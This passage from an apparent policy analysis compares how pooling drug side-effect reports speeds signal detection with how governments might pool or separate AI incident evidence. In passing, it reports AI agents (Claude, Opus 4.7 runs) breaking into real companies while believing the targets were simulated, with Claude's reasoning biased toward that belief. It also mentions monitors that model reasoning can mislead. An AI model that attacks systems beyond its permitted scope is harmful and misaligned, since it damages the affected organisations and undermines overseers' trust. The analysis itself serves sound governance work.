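Farquhar, in *Change-Point Detection Complements Disproportionality Analysis for Emerging Adverse Events in Established Drugs*, measured how much time pooling reports saves. He took 31 pairs of a drug and a side effect that had led Australia's regulator to act. For each pair, he looked for the first quarter in which reports of the side effect jumped, using Australian reports alone, reports from the much larger American database, and both together.

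The pooled reports revealed the problem a median of eight quarters (two years) sooner than the Australian reports alone. The gain was 15 quarters for weaker signals and four for stronger ones. But compared with the American reports alone, the median gain was zero. In 27 of the 31 cases, the pooled and American reports revealed the problem in the same quarter. Farquhar concludes that Australia benefited from access to the larger American database, not from combining the two.

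The exception was a heart inflammation linked to the antipsychotic clozapine. Australia had almost as many reports of it as the United States, and the pooled result followed the Australian data. Eight problems were detected in the American reports but not the Australian ones, and one was detected in the Australian reports but not the American ones. The study compared timing only for side effects already known to be real, so it cannot show how many extra false alarms pooling would cause.

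This fits the arithmetic for unequal shares. A government that receives few AI incident reports could gain years from access to a larger collection, but the owner of that collection might gain very little. If the AI Office received most of the world's incident reports, it would have little need for Australia's, and Australia might have to offer something else, such as detailed logs of its own breach.

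Governments also have to analyse the data they pool. A European Medicines Agency evaluation found that statistical screening of the EU's shared database revealed problems earlier than routine methods in about 54% of cases involving an important side effect, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010).

#### Duplicates and uneven reporting

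The same report can enter a pool more than once. After Panajotovikj and Mestres removed duplicates, VigiBase shrank from 42.4 million reports to 39.5 million. It also contained more than half of the American drug database, so adding the two together would have counted about 11 million reports twice.

Duplicates would matter more in a pool of AI incidents because there are so few incidents. If a developer, the company it attacked and a national cyber agency each report the same break-in, an analyst who waits for three reports before announcing a pattern could announce one from a single event. But merging reports too readily loses information. For instance, the four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked one company could count as one incident or as four repetitions of the same mistake, and the second description is more informative about the model. Medical databases make reports easier to match by using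 standard codes for drugs and symptoms. Analysts would need something similar to match AI incident reports, such as exact times and network addresses.

Reporting is also uneven across regions. Excluding reports about Covid-19 vaccines, the Americas supplied about 44% of the VigiBase reports whose region was known, while the WHO's African region, with more than a billion people, supplied 1.6%. A side effect that mainly affects African patients could therefore be hard to detect even in the world's largest database of side-effect reports. A global pool of AI incident reports would probably be similarly biased towards countries with reporting laws and good security teams.

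More data can make a signal harder to detect. VigiBase had more reports than the American database but produced fewer statistical signals, about 1.2 million compared with 1.6 million. Panajotovikj and Mestres suggest that mixing reports from countries with different habits may weaken the link between a drug and its effects in the data.

Analysts can avoid some of this by recording where each report came from. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* describes a European research project, PROTECT, which found that separating reports by patients' age and country of origin worked better than adjusting for those differences in one combined figure. Governments that pool AI evidence could likewise label each result with the model version, settings and scoring method, and combine only the results that match.

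The comparison with medicine is limited because known AI agent incidents numbered only in the dozens by autumn 2026, far too few for the statistical methods that work on millions of reports. For now, a pool of AI reports would be useful mainly because a few experts could read all of them.

### The case for separate regimes

Governments that work separately may produce more evidence in total than they would under a single system, partly because they can check one another's results. *Safety profile of entrectinib in NSCLC*, a study of a lung cancer drug, found 23 signals in both American and Japanese reports, 58 only in the American ones and 8 only in the Japanese ones. The 23 are more convincing because two different systems produced them. Some of the other 66 may be mistakes, but some may be real effects that only one system could detect.

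Different reporting systems also record different problems. Drug abuse, incorrect use and faulty products were prominent in American reports about the opioid fentanyl, while Japanese reports mostly concerned acute reactions such as slowed breathing and delirium, according to *Integrated pharmacovigilance of fentanyl*. This may be partly because doctors write most of the Japanese reports, while consumers write more than half of the American ones. Someone who had only the Japanese reports would know little about fentanyl abuse.

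Using different testing methods can make governments much more likely to find a fault. Suppose that any one method has a 40% chance of revealing a hidden fault in a model. Five institutes that all use the same method, with the same weaknesses, still have about a 40% chance. If they use five methods whose weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. Real methods would share some weaknesses, so the true figure would be between the two. Governments that agree on one standard test to make their results comparable would give up some of this advantage.

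Separate laws also lead governments to ask for different things. If every government had adopted California's threshold, no regulator would have had a right to a report on the Hugging Face break-in. But the European Commission judged the companies' voluntary statements insufficient and demanded more, Hardwareluxx reports, citing Euronews. A single set of rules could be stricter than California's, but probably not if both Washington and Beijing had to accept it.

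Public disclosures spread evidence without any agreement between governments. For example, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's search, which a confidential report to regulators might not have done. Anthropic identified its three July incidents by the day after it started looking, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic has since published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so institutes in any country can study it.

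Separate systems also have no single point of failure. If every country relied on one body for its evidence, a theft, a political order or a mistaken judgment there would affect them all. In July, for example, Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had believed it was attacking simulated systems. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its own earlier claims about what the model believed had been too strong. Governments that had all relied on the July account would have made the same mistake, and combining their assessments would not have corrected it.

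One alert authority can sometimes detect a problem without shared data. In 2010, emergency doctors in Western Australia noticed that an unusual number of children were having fevers and seizures after a flu vaccination. The vaccine came off the market 10 days later, according to *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination*, though an inquiry criticised the delays. The doctors did not need a global database because the cases were obvious and close together. The Poisson calculation assumes instead that incidents are scattered evenly among regulators.

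### When the extra evidence outweighs the loss

Most of these advantages come from collecting evidence separately, which governments can do and still share what they find. Five institutes can use five methods and then exchange the results. Secrecy itself helps mainly when sharing would reduce what governments can collect. For example, a developer may tell one trusted regulator things that it would not put in a report for twenty regulators.

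In the earlier illustration, secrecy would have to roughly double the number of reports to make up for the lack of sharing. Five regulators that share nothing would need about 12 reports a year between them to have the same 94% chance of recognising the fault as an office that sees all six. Such an increase seems possible where companies can choose what to report, but much less likely where the law already requires them to report. Even then, 94% would be the chance that at least one of the five recognises the fault, while each regulator alone would have a 43% chance.

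The case for separate regimes is stronger than the case for sharing when a single report is enough to recognise the danger. If someone publishes that an AI agent has broken into a company, as Hugging Face did, other governments do not need two more examples before they act. Separate work is also better when the main worry is a flawed method, such as a monitor that a model's reasoning can mislead, because a second institute with a different approach is then more useful than another thousand runs of the same test.

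The loss is greater when each incident looks minor and the incidents happen in different countries. It is greatest for small countries. In the illustration, a country that receives 2% of the reports has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of recognising the fault in a given year. Such a country benefits greatly if even one more government publishes its findings, but not if a dozen more investigate thoroughly and keep the results secret.
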